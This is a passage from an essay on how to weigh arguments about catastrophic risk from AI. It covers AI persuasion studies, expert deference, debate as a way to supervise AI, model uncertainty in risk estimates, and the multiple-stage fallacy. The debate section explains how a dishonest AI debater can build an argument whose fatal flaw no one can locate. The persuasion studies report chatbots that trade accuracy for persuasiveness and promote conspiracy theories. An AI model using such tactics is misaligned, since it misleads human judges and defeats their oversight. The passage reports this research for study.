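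Some of these chatbots chose among drafts much like the advocate in the table. At each turn they generated 12 or 20 possible replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Commercial models became only about 0.6 points more persuasive, perhaps because their replies varied less.

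Prompting models to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy. Models with this prompt moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims accurate overall, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. But the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when they prompted it to use information. They estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

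The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The simplest explanation is that listeners responded to the number of claims, and that models that made more claims also got more of them wrong.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It matched AI models against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. The AI lost its advantage when it had to write at human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained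 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought her partner had made things up. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Political opinions have no agreed correct answers, so these experiments can't give a likelihood ratio for the conclusions themselves. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving one. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory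 raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size could have been due to chance. For someone who learns only that a chatbot like this shifted her opinion somewhat, the likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

The ratio isn't exactly 1, because large shifts were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory and in only 7% of those who heard the case for one. For a listener who can't tell which side has the facts, a shift that large favours what the chatbot told her by a ratio of about 2.3. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed the model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 when it argued for one, partly because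 it sometimes argued against the conspiracy it was supposed to promote. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a similar advantage for models that defend the answer they already favour, although their arguments for the opposite answer could be more elaborate and of higher quality.

A listener therefore has better reason to update when something discourages the advocate from lying, such as a reputation or an opponent who will reply. But an advocate can still mislead her with true statements. The chatbot instructed to be accurate raised belief in conspiracies a little by picking true facts and leaving out their context.

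### Deferring to experts

Alexander deferred to professors about ancient history. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2005) recommends deferring to experts quite generally. He compares three ways for an ordinary person to approach a public controversy: adopt the view of most experts, give up on finding the answer, or weigh the arguments herself. He favors the first, although teachers usually recommend the third. If she had two instruments for detecting some property, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and could use only one, she would use the more accurate one. Huemer argues that she should make the same choice when the less accurate instrument is her own mind.

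If the experts agree, then, she should believe them. If she weighs the arguments herself, she will either reach the same view, which gains her nothing, or a different one, which is more likely to be wrong than theirs. If the experts disagree, Huemer thinks she should suspend judgment. People with more knowledge and time have failed to settle the question, so she has little reason to trust her own answer.

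Huemer also describes an undergraduate who comes to office hours and says that, after careful study, he has settled a long-running dispute about the nature of ethics. Almost no professor would adopt the student's view because of that report. But if his study is too unreliable to convince the professor, it is hard to see why it should convince the student.

The comparison of instruments applies only if she can use just one. If she can use both, starts from even odds, and the two err independently, then her own judgment, which is right 60% of the time, raises her credence in the experts' answer from 80% to about 86% when she agrees with them and lowers it to about 73% when she doesn't. Her opinion never changes which answer is more likely, only how sure she should be. Huemer considers this kind of compromise but rejects it because people give their own impressions too much weight and the possible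 gain is too small to justify the risk.

Suspending judgment also does little to help someone who has to act. If half the engineers give the dam a 1% chance of breaking and the other half give it 40%, a resident still has to decide whether to move. Averaging the two estimates gives her a credence of about 20%, which is still a definite opinion. She might do better by examining the engineers' arguments to find out why they disagree. Researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk from AI also differ widely, so a person who wants to defer to them must first choose which researchers to trust, which also takes some critical thinking.

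Deferring to experts is also difficult when an argument is new. Experts can't have a settled view of an argument that none of them has studied, so their silence doesn't show that they reject it, and somebody has to be the first to assess it. Huemer relies on this point to defend his own thesis. Most philosophers favour critical thinking, so a reader who deferred to them would reject the thesis. He answers that he is addressing the experts, who have to judge his argument before anyone can defer to them about it. He also makes exceptions for private decisions that no expert has discussed and for cases where there is evidence that bias has kept the experts from looking properly. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, and ties its value instead to forming a critical identity. This may be a good reason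 to practise critical thinking, but it doesn't make an amateur's conclusions more likely to be true.

### Ways of arguing that can defend anything

In the 2025 essay *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes judging a style of reasoning by how hard it is to misuse it to defend something you had already decided on for other reasons. He likens this to the rule that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and warns that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". A style of reasoning that can produce a persuasive case for either answer has a likelihood ratio near 1, whichever answer it supports in a given case.

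The essay draws its examples from the AI and cryptocurrency communities and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Buterin recommends that people hold some principles that clever reasoning can't override and avoid incentives that would distort their thinking. So he advises would-be AI safety researchers not to work for a company that is speeding up progress towards the most capable fully autonomous AI. Employees of such a company can nearly always find a plausible argument that they do more good by staying, and their salaries give them a reason to look for one.

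These are mostly rules about what to do and give little guidance on what to believe. A person can refuse the job and still have no idea how likely a catastrophe is. A fixed principle may also be mistaken, and someone who lets no argument override it will be slow to discover the mistake. Buterin's test is more useful when a listener applies it to both sides. A person can use "This technology could end the world, so almost any sacrifice is justified" to support a great many policies, or "People have always predicted disaster, so we can ignore this prediction" to dismiss every warning, including correct ones.

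### Flaws that nobody can find

Even a listener with an honest expert on her side may not learn what is wrong with an argument. Researchers ran into this problem while studying debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people can't check directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and that a human then judge which agent gave the most true and useful information. They hoped the honest agent could keep narrowing the dispute over a flaw in its opponent's case until it was simple enough for the judge to settle.

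Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested the method with human debaters, often on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody knows. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that factors exist, so she knows that one of the two claims is false, but she can't say which without knowing something about the factors that nobody knows. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a judge for long, because finding the factors is so obviously harder than proving that they exist, but their physics examples had no such obvious clue.

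They also give a recipe for the dishonest debater. He starts with the answer he has to defend and looks for a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, but has only about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. He asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports his answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. His argument then almost certainly includes false subclaims, but neither he nor his opponent knows which ones they are.

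A judge learns little from checking a few steps of a long argument that a single flaw could ruin. Suppose the argument has a hundred steps and is either entirely correct or has exactly one flaw. If she checks ten steps at random, she is certain to find no flaw in the correct argument and 90% likely to find none in the flawed one, so finding none gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.11. Finding no flaw in fifty steps would raise the ratio to 2, and she would have to check all hundred to be sure the argument is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people should trust a long argument only if random checks would be likely to expose a flaw. That requires either an argument short enough to check or one whose conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong.

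The problem also affects people who are telling the truth. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably 90% confident of something but can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step, because their confidence rests partly on experience. A listener who rejects every argument she can't follow will reject many good ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a human can answer. The prover earns a reward for correctly pointing out an error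 in the estimator's probabilities, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick one of the nine true ones, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and will gain very little. The estimator can therefore win without identifying the false subclaim, which was not possible under the old rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, compete successfully against a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power. Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in how the first version of the theorem defined the stability of an argument.

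The drawback is that some correct arguments lose. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities make little difference to the conclusion. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so the method needs arguments that split into only a few subclaims at a time.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler set of rules for the same class of problems, with guarantees that hold for each question and not just on average. It illustrates stability with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose a debater says that two-thirds of the papers meet that standard. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers he cites must be wrong or unsupportive, so a critic who checks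 ten of them at random has about a 94% chance of catching him. But if he cites only 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one could overturn the claim, and the critic would have to check all 50. The new rules let her object that the claim is too sensitive to single errors, and he loses the debate even if all 50 papers are good.

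## The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Better rules for debate can help a judge catch hidden flaws, but not all of them. A person who finds nothing wrong with an argument still has to estimate the chance that it is flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to include that chance in an estimate of risk. The paper focuses on reassuring calculations, but its method applies equally to alarming ones.

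### A one-in-a-billion risk

Suppose a careful report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Call the catastrophe X, and let A be the claim that the report's argument is sound, which for a risk calculation means free of any flaw that matters to its result. The report's authors had to assume that their argument was sound, so their figure is P(X | A) and not P(X). A reader who wants P(X) has to allow for both possibilities. If ¬A means that the argument is unsound, then

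P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A),

and the definition of conditional probability turns this into

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

Ord and colleagues imagine an argument that looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and suppose that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, while the probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

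This chance of a flaw, P(¬A), is model uncertainty, meaning doubt about the reasoning behind an estimate rather than the numbers fed into it. It matters most when the estimate is extreme. With the same two one-in-a-thousand figures, a reported risk of 10% would fall only to 9.99%. The stakes matter too, since an extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if a billion people might die but not if one house might burn down.

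### Where the flaws come from

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in three ways. Its background theory may be inadequate, the model built on that theory may leave out something important, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. The probability that the argument is sound is P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T is an adequate theory, M an adequate model and C a correct calculation. This assumes that calculation mistakes don't depend on whether the theory and model are adequate. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many problems but not for an electron's orbit.

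History has examples of each. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

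Error rates are harder to establish. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. When hospital staff gave a drug, they got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes. Many of these mistakes were too small to change a conclusion, and a physicist checking a safety report may be more careful than a busy nurse. But journals don't retract every seriously flawed paper. These figures suggest that one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance that a long scientific argument is flawed, though they can't give the rate for any particular argument.

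### What a machine-checked proof removes

Computers can now almost eliminate the chance that a proof contains an invalid step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Nobody could check a proof of that length this way by hand.

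The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof relies on only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

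The communities used several checkers because a checker can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner supervised AI models as they wrote a new checker and proved it consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that this proof assumes the consistency of set theory and doesn't rule out bugs in the software that runs the checker. So Breitner also made a version in a second programming language, and that version is very unlikely to have the same bug.

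Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had never said otherwise.

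The gap is much wider for claims about the world. Anyone could write the four-line argument about AI disempowering humanity in Lean, and a computer would confirm at once that the conclusion follows, just as it would for the version about toasters. Suppose a risk analysis has a 90% chance of using an adequate theory, a 70% chance of using an adequate model given that theory, and a 99% chance of correct calculations. Its chance of being sound is about 62%, and checking the calculations perfectly would raise that only to 63%.

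### Particle colliders and layers of argument

Ord and colleagues tested their method on fears that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State would create a clump of "strange matter" that converted the whole planet. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, many at higher energies, and have not destroyed the Moon or stars. An influential 1999 paper developed this argument in about 30 steps and put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk the paper calculated.

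The argument turned out to have a flaw. Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

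Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva could make a black hole. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how the case for the collider's safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists assured people that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, reported in 2003 that any black hole would quickly evaporate, but the next year a pioneer of the theory behind that claim questioned it. CERN then commissioned new work, which led to a much more elaborate paper in 2008.

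Ord and colleagues asked how reliable such arguments would have to be. They counted the Earth's destruction as at least 6.5 billion deaths. If people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it would be too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

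One reason for a low figure is that physicists had found several mistakes in the safety arguments by 2008, and each time the repaired argument still implied safety. Johnson is more suspicious of this pattern. CERN's own physicists did much of the work, and one of them, John Ellis, said in 2010 that the reviews were a "foregone conclusion" because every new worry came back to the cosmic-ray argument. But if reviewers would have reported that the collider was safe whatever they found, their reports are weak evidence. The LHC's uneventful running since then settles little, because it was almost equally likely whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

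The 2008 paper, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, is stronger than its predecessors because its argument has several layers. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they don't, they would have to shed their electric charge quickly for those made in a collider to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays are harmless, and current physics suggests that they can't. If they can, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

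If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if one in ten of the flaws that could invalidate the first would also invalidate the second, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000. A second argument that uses the same theory as the first, or that the same team wrote, therefore adds less assurance than an independent one would.

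### Doubts about doubts

The argument that every argument might be flawed might itself be flawed. David Hume raised this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in a section on scepticism with regard to reason. A person who is nearly sure of something should allow for the chance that she has misjudged it, then for the chance that her estimate of that chance is mistaken, and so on without end. Hume thought that each allowance weakens her confidence a little, and that the rules of logic therefore require "a total extinction of belief and evidence". Someone who began at 99% and multiplied by 99% for each new doubt would be below 1% after 500 doubts. Hume added that nobody can think this way, because nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe.

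The multiplication leaves out the second term of the formula. A claim can be true even if a person's reasons for it are bad, so each doubt should move her towards the credence she would have without those reasons, which is seldom zero. Doubts about a doubt also need not always point the same way. If she puts her error rate at 1% but thinks it equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the average is still 1% and her credence stays the same. She needs to lower her credence only if she learns something new, such as that she tends to underestimate her mistakes.

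Ord and colleagues applied their method to their own paper. In their example, a safety report puts a risk at one in a billion, and their method puts it at one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the reader should give 90% of the weight to the first figure and 10% to the second. The result is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported risk. Further doubts of this sort would change the weights, but the answer would stay between the two figures.

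### Doubting an alarming argument

The same correction lowers a very high estimate. Suppose an argument implies a 90% risk of catastrophe and has a 30% chance of being sound, and the risk would be 2% if it were unsound. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.284, or about 28%. The 2% is the fallback, the credence a person would have if she learned that the argument was unsound. The less she trusts the argument, the more her overall estimate depends on the fallback.

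| Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback 0.1% | Fallback 2% | Fallback 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 81% | 83% |
| 30% | 27% | 28% | 41% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 24% |

A low estimate of the risk requires more than a vague feeling that the argument might be wrong somewhere. To end up at 3% with a fallback of 2%, a person has to think the argument has only about a 1% chance of being sound. A second, fully independent argument with the same figures would raise the chance that at least one is sound from 30% to 51% and the risk from 28% to about 47%.

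The 30% has to be her credence after considering all her evidence, including any against the conclusion. The woman who noticed that an argument's premises entailed its conclusion should use the 7% she ended up giving the premises, not her original 60%. With a fallback of 5%, the formula gives the same 12% as before, whereas using 60% would give 62%. Good separate evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely can justify a credence well below 28%, because it is also evidence that the argument is unsound.

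### Choosing a fallback

People often get a fallback estimate from a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander shows that two reference classes can give very different estimates of the risk from AI. Humanity has made about a hundred major inventions since it began farming, and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But on Alexander's count, more intelligent species have succeeded their predecessors about a dozen times in human ancestry and wiped them out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Alexander borrows the term "reference class tennis" for this kind of exchange and says people need arguments for preferring one class to another.

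Both comparisons have weaknesses. Most inventions had no goals and couldn't act on their own. Successor species weren't built by their predecessors, and a species that slowly evolves into another hasn't been wiped out by it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the second comparison altogether. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, opposes treating AI as something like a separate species.

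Another possible source for the fallback is the long record of failed predictions of doom. The record is good evidence that people who predict disaster are often wrong, and so a reason to trust any one prediction less. But as a source for the fallback, it has the same flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record of such predictions would contain only failures however dangerous the world was. Predictions of smaller disasters, such as famines or financial crashes, are a fairer test because people survive to record the correct ones.

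A comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes a narrower version about AI. Safety researchers worried about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then about models trained with 10²⁴, and both turned out to be safe. How much this proves depends on what the researchers predicted. If they had said that disaster was likely at those levels, they were wrong. If they had said that it would become likely only with much more capable systems, the safe models are like the years when the reservoir behind the dam was half empty. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal makes a similar point about deaths that AI has already caused. A trend line through them would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that estimate would cover only today's technology.

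A person who can't choose between two reference classes can take a weighted average of their estimates. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record, gives a risk of about 1% based on a hundred harmless inventions and about 93% based on a dozen displaced species. If she gives the inventions 95% of the weight, her fallback is about 5.6%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the displaced species. So she needs to be very sure that the comparison with displaced species is wrong before she can use a fallback near 1%.

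### Radical uncertainty

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution in March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can make such estimates. He pointed out that people had no idea what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and recommended "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely, including extinction. Cowen also thinks that people who keep arguing about the future drift towards pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it would hold together. He thinks society should go ahead with AI because the long period of stability that Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, and AI's benefits would at least give them something in return. He still favoured AI safety work and had helped to fund some of it.

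Alexander replied that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which infers "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, nobody would know what to expect, and that uncertainty wouldn't be reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which was to kill everybody, wouldn't make the risk 1%, because the items aren't equally likely and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more of them. Extinction could also happen in many different ways. If there were forty, each with a 1% chance of being the one that happened, the total risk would be 40%.

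Alexander put his own estimate at 33% and wanted Cowen to give a number too. He is less convincing when he says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. This makes her answer depend on how she divides up the possibilities, the same mistake he finds in the list of a hundred scenarios. For example, "humanity dies out", "humanity loses control but survives" and "humanity stays in control" can't each have a probability of 50%.

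Cowen's remark about how easy it is to argue for destruction is a good reason to lower P(A) for any particular argument about AI, but it doesn't help with the fallback. The claim that AI will go ahead anyway doesn't reduce the risk, although it may change what is worth doing about it.

### Arguments that get little weight

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has defended a more careful way of limiting an uncertain argument's influence on a decision. His *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) contrasts two ways of making decisions. A sequence thinker builds one model, puts her best guess into each part and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weighs the results against one another.

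Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research towards colonising space. The sequence thinker marks the space charity down for its speculative assumptions, doubts about its competence, expert opinion and the poor record of such projects. She may still favour it because the potential benefit is so large. The cluster thinker "sandboxes" the uncertain calculation, limiting its weight however large a benefit it implies, and favours the vaccine charity because the perspectives she trusts more support it. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another then counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as important.

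The formula alone can't justify that equal treatment. If an argument for a tenfold difference has a 50% chance of being sound, an argument for a 100,000-fold difference contributes the same amount only if its chance is 0.005%. Karnofsky gives some reason to expect the chance of soundness to fall steeply. If one part of a forecasting system differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, its builders would suspect a bug. But the chance of a mistake needn't rise in exact proportion to the size of the claim. The difficulty is smaller for credences, because no probability can exceed 100%. A 90% risk, for example, is only 45 times a fallback of 2%.

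Karnofsky defends cluster thinking as a way to make good decisions, not to form accurate beliefs. It doesn't make every speculative probability tiny. A drunk person who concludes that she should jump from a height should distrust her whole chain of reasoning and do what people normally do, since she would make any corrections with the same impaired mind. But Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because sequence thinking produces new ideas and lays out assumptions for others to criticise. He had resisted several ideas that seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, including some about global catastrophic risks, but later decided their supporters had researched them more thoroughly than it appeared.

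A cluster thinker may say that she sees no problem with an argument but isn't giving it much weight. Karnofsky recommends persuading her by making the argument less uncertain, for example by testing its weakest estimate or finding a quite different line of reasoning that leads to the same conclusion. Showing her again that the argument has no visible flaw won't help.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

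In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too uncertain for governments to use. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing similar past events, but they think no past events are similar enough to extinction caused by AI to be useful. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones should occur, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. That leaves personal judgment, and people who have studied the question give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

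A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimates of rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. So a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks enormously and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

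This is a strong case against trusting any particular number, including a low one. A forecaster who said "one in a million" about events that really happen once in 10,000 times could also go thousands of questions without the error being detected. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk, and asked how they could be confident of it. Englander added that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor scrutinise high estimates more closely because people use them to justify restrictions. That is a principle about who must justify what to the public, and a person can accept it without lowering her credence.

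Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, disagreed more broadly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that giving probabilities to rare and unprecedented events is useful and can benefit policymakers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, where a good record does show skill, but they doubt that this skill carries over to forecasts of extinction.

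Their more recent work focuses on questions that tests can help answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, with more effort on making society resilient. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, a premise of many forecasts of explosive progress, and have begun to test it with open-ended research tasks. In the first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

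## Errors in multiplying the probabilities of successive steps

Many people doubt a forecast of catastrophe because so much would have to happen first. They can make that doubt precise by listing the steps, giving each one a probability and multiplying, which often produces a tiny number. Carlsmith and others who take the risk from AI seriously also multiply steps. The arithmetic is valid, but modest errors in the individual probabilities can compound into an enormous error in the result.

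### The chain rule

Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Repeating this for further events gives the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

Each factor in the product is the probability of a step given that every earlier step has happened. The rule holds for any events and gives the exact probability that they all happen, whereas Adams's theorem gave only a minimum. The conditions can be dropped only if the steps are independent.

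Suppose a traveller has an 80% chance of catching her train to the airport. Her chance of making her flight is 95% if she catches the train and 5% if she misses it. The probability that she catches both is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, and her overall chance of making the flight is 77%. If she multiplied 80% by 77%, she would get only 62%, because she would be counting the risk of missing the train twice.

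### Trump's six stages of doom

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver's article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed six stages Trump had to survive: the crowded early race, closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the contest for delegates and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave him about a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%, which rounds to 2%. On a podcast that month, according to Gizmodo, a BuzzFeed journalist put Trump's chances at 0% and one of Silver's colleagues put them at negative 10%.

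Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't prove the forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. His win favours a forecaster who said 12% over one who said 2% by a likelihood ratio of six, which is some evidence but not decisive.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, provided a better test of Silver's estimates partway through the race. Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that after Trump had passed the first four stages, the markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%. To match the market, those two stages needed chances of something like 90% and 80%. The traders also had information beyond the four successes, such as recent polls and which rivals were left. But the gap is large enough to suggest that Silver's 50% figures were too low given that Trump had already passed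 four stages.

In May 2016 Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate, in a passage quoted in MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). Correcting only the last two stages would have raised the original forecast to just 4.6%. Reaching 12% would also have required chances of about 63% at each of the first four stages. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with Silver's admission that he had not built a real statistical model. In *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, Silver (2026) still called the forecast the biggest mistake of his career.

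### Yudkowsky's three errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, used Silver's article to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. This means making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying badly estimated probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks three errors usually produce the fallacy.

People forget to condition each step's probability on the earlier steps having happened. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 going into the later contests, when the chain rule required him to picture a Trump who had just won the earlier ones. Even someone who knows the rule can revise the later figures too little, because imagining a surprise tends to change people's minds much less than living through it.

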